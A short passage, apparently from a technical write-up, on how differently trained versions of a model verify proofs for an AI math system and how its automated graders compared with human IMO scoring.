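| All three versions | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs. The version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of them, while the general model would have rejected only two. So models with a common origin can catch one another's errors if their training differs enough. The system used the two trained versions and accepted a proof only if all 16 votes were in favor. This rejected most correct proofs, but a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, whereas a wrong acceptance ends the search with a bad proof.

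One proof still passed all 24 judgements, although the outside jury gave it 0 out of 7. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a simple counterexample refutes its answer.

At the IMO, the outside models graded no more accurately than Nemotron. Moshkov and colleagues later had the jury grade the competition proofs, and both the jury and the system's own verifier gave them about 32 points, while the official score was 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the jury and the verifier gave credit that the human graders did not.
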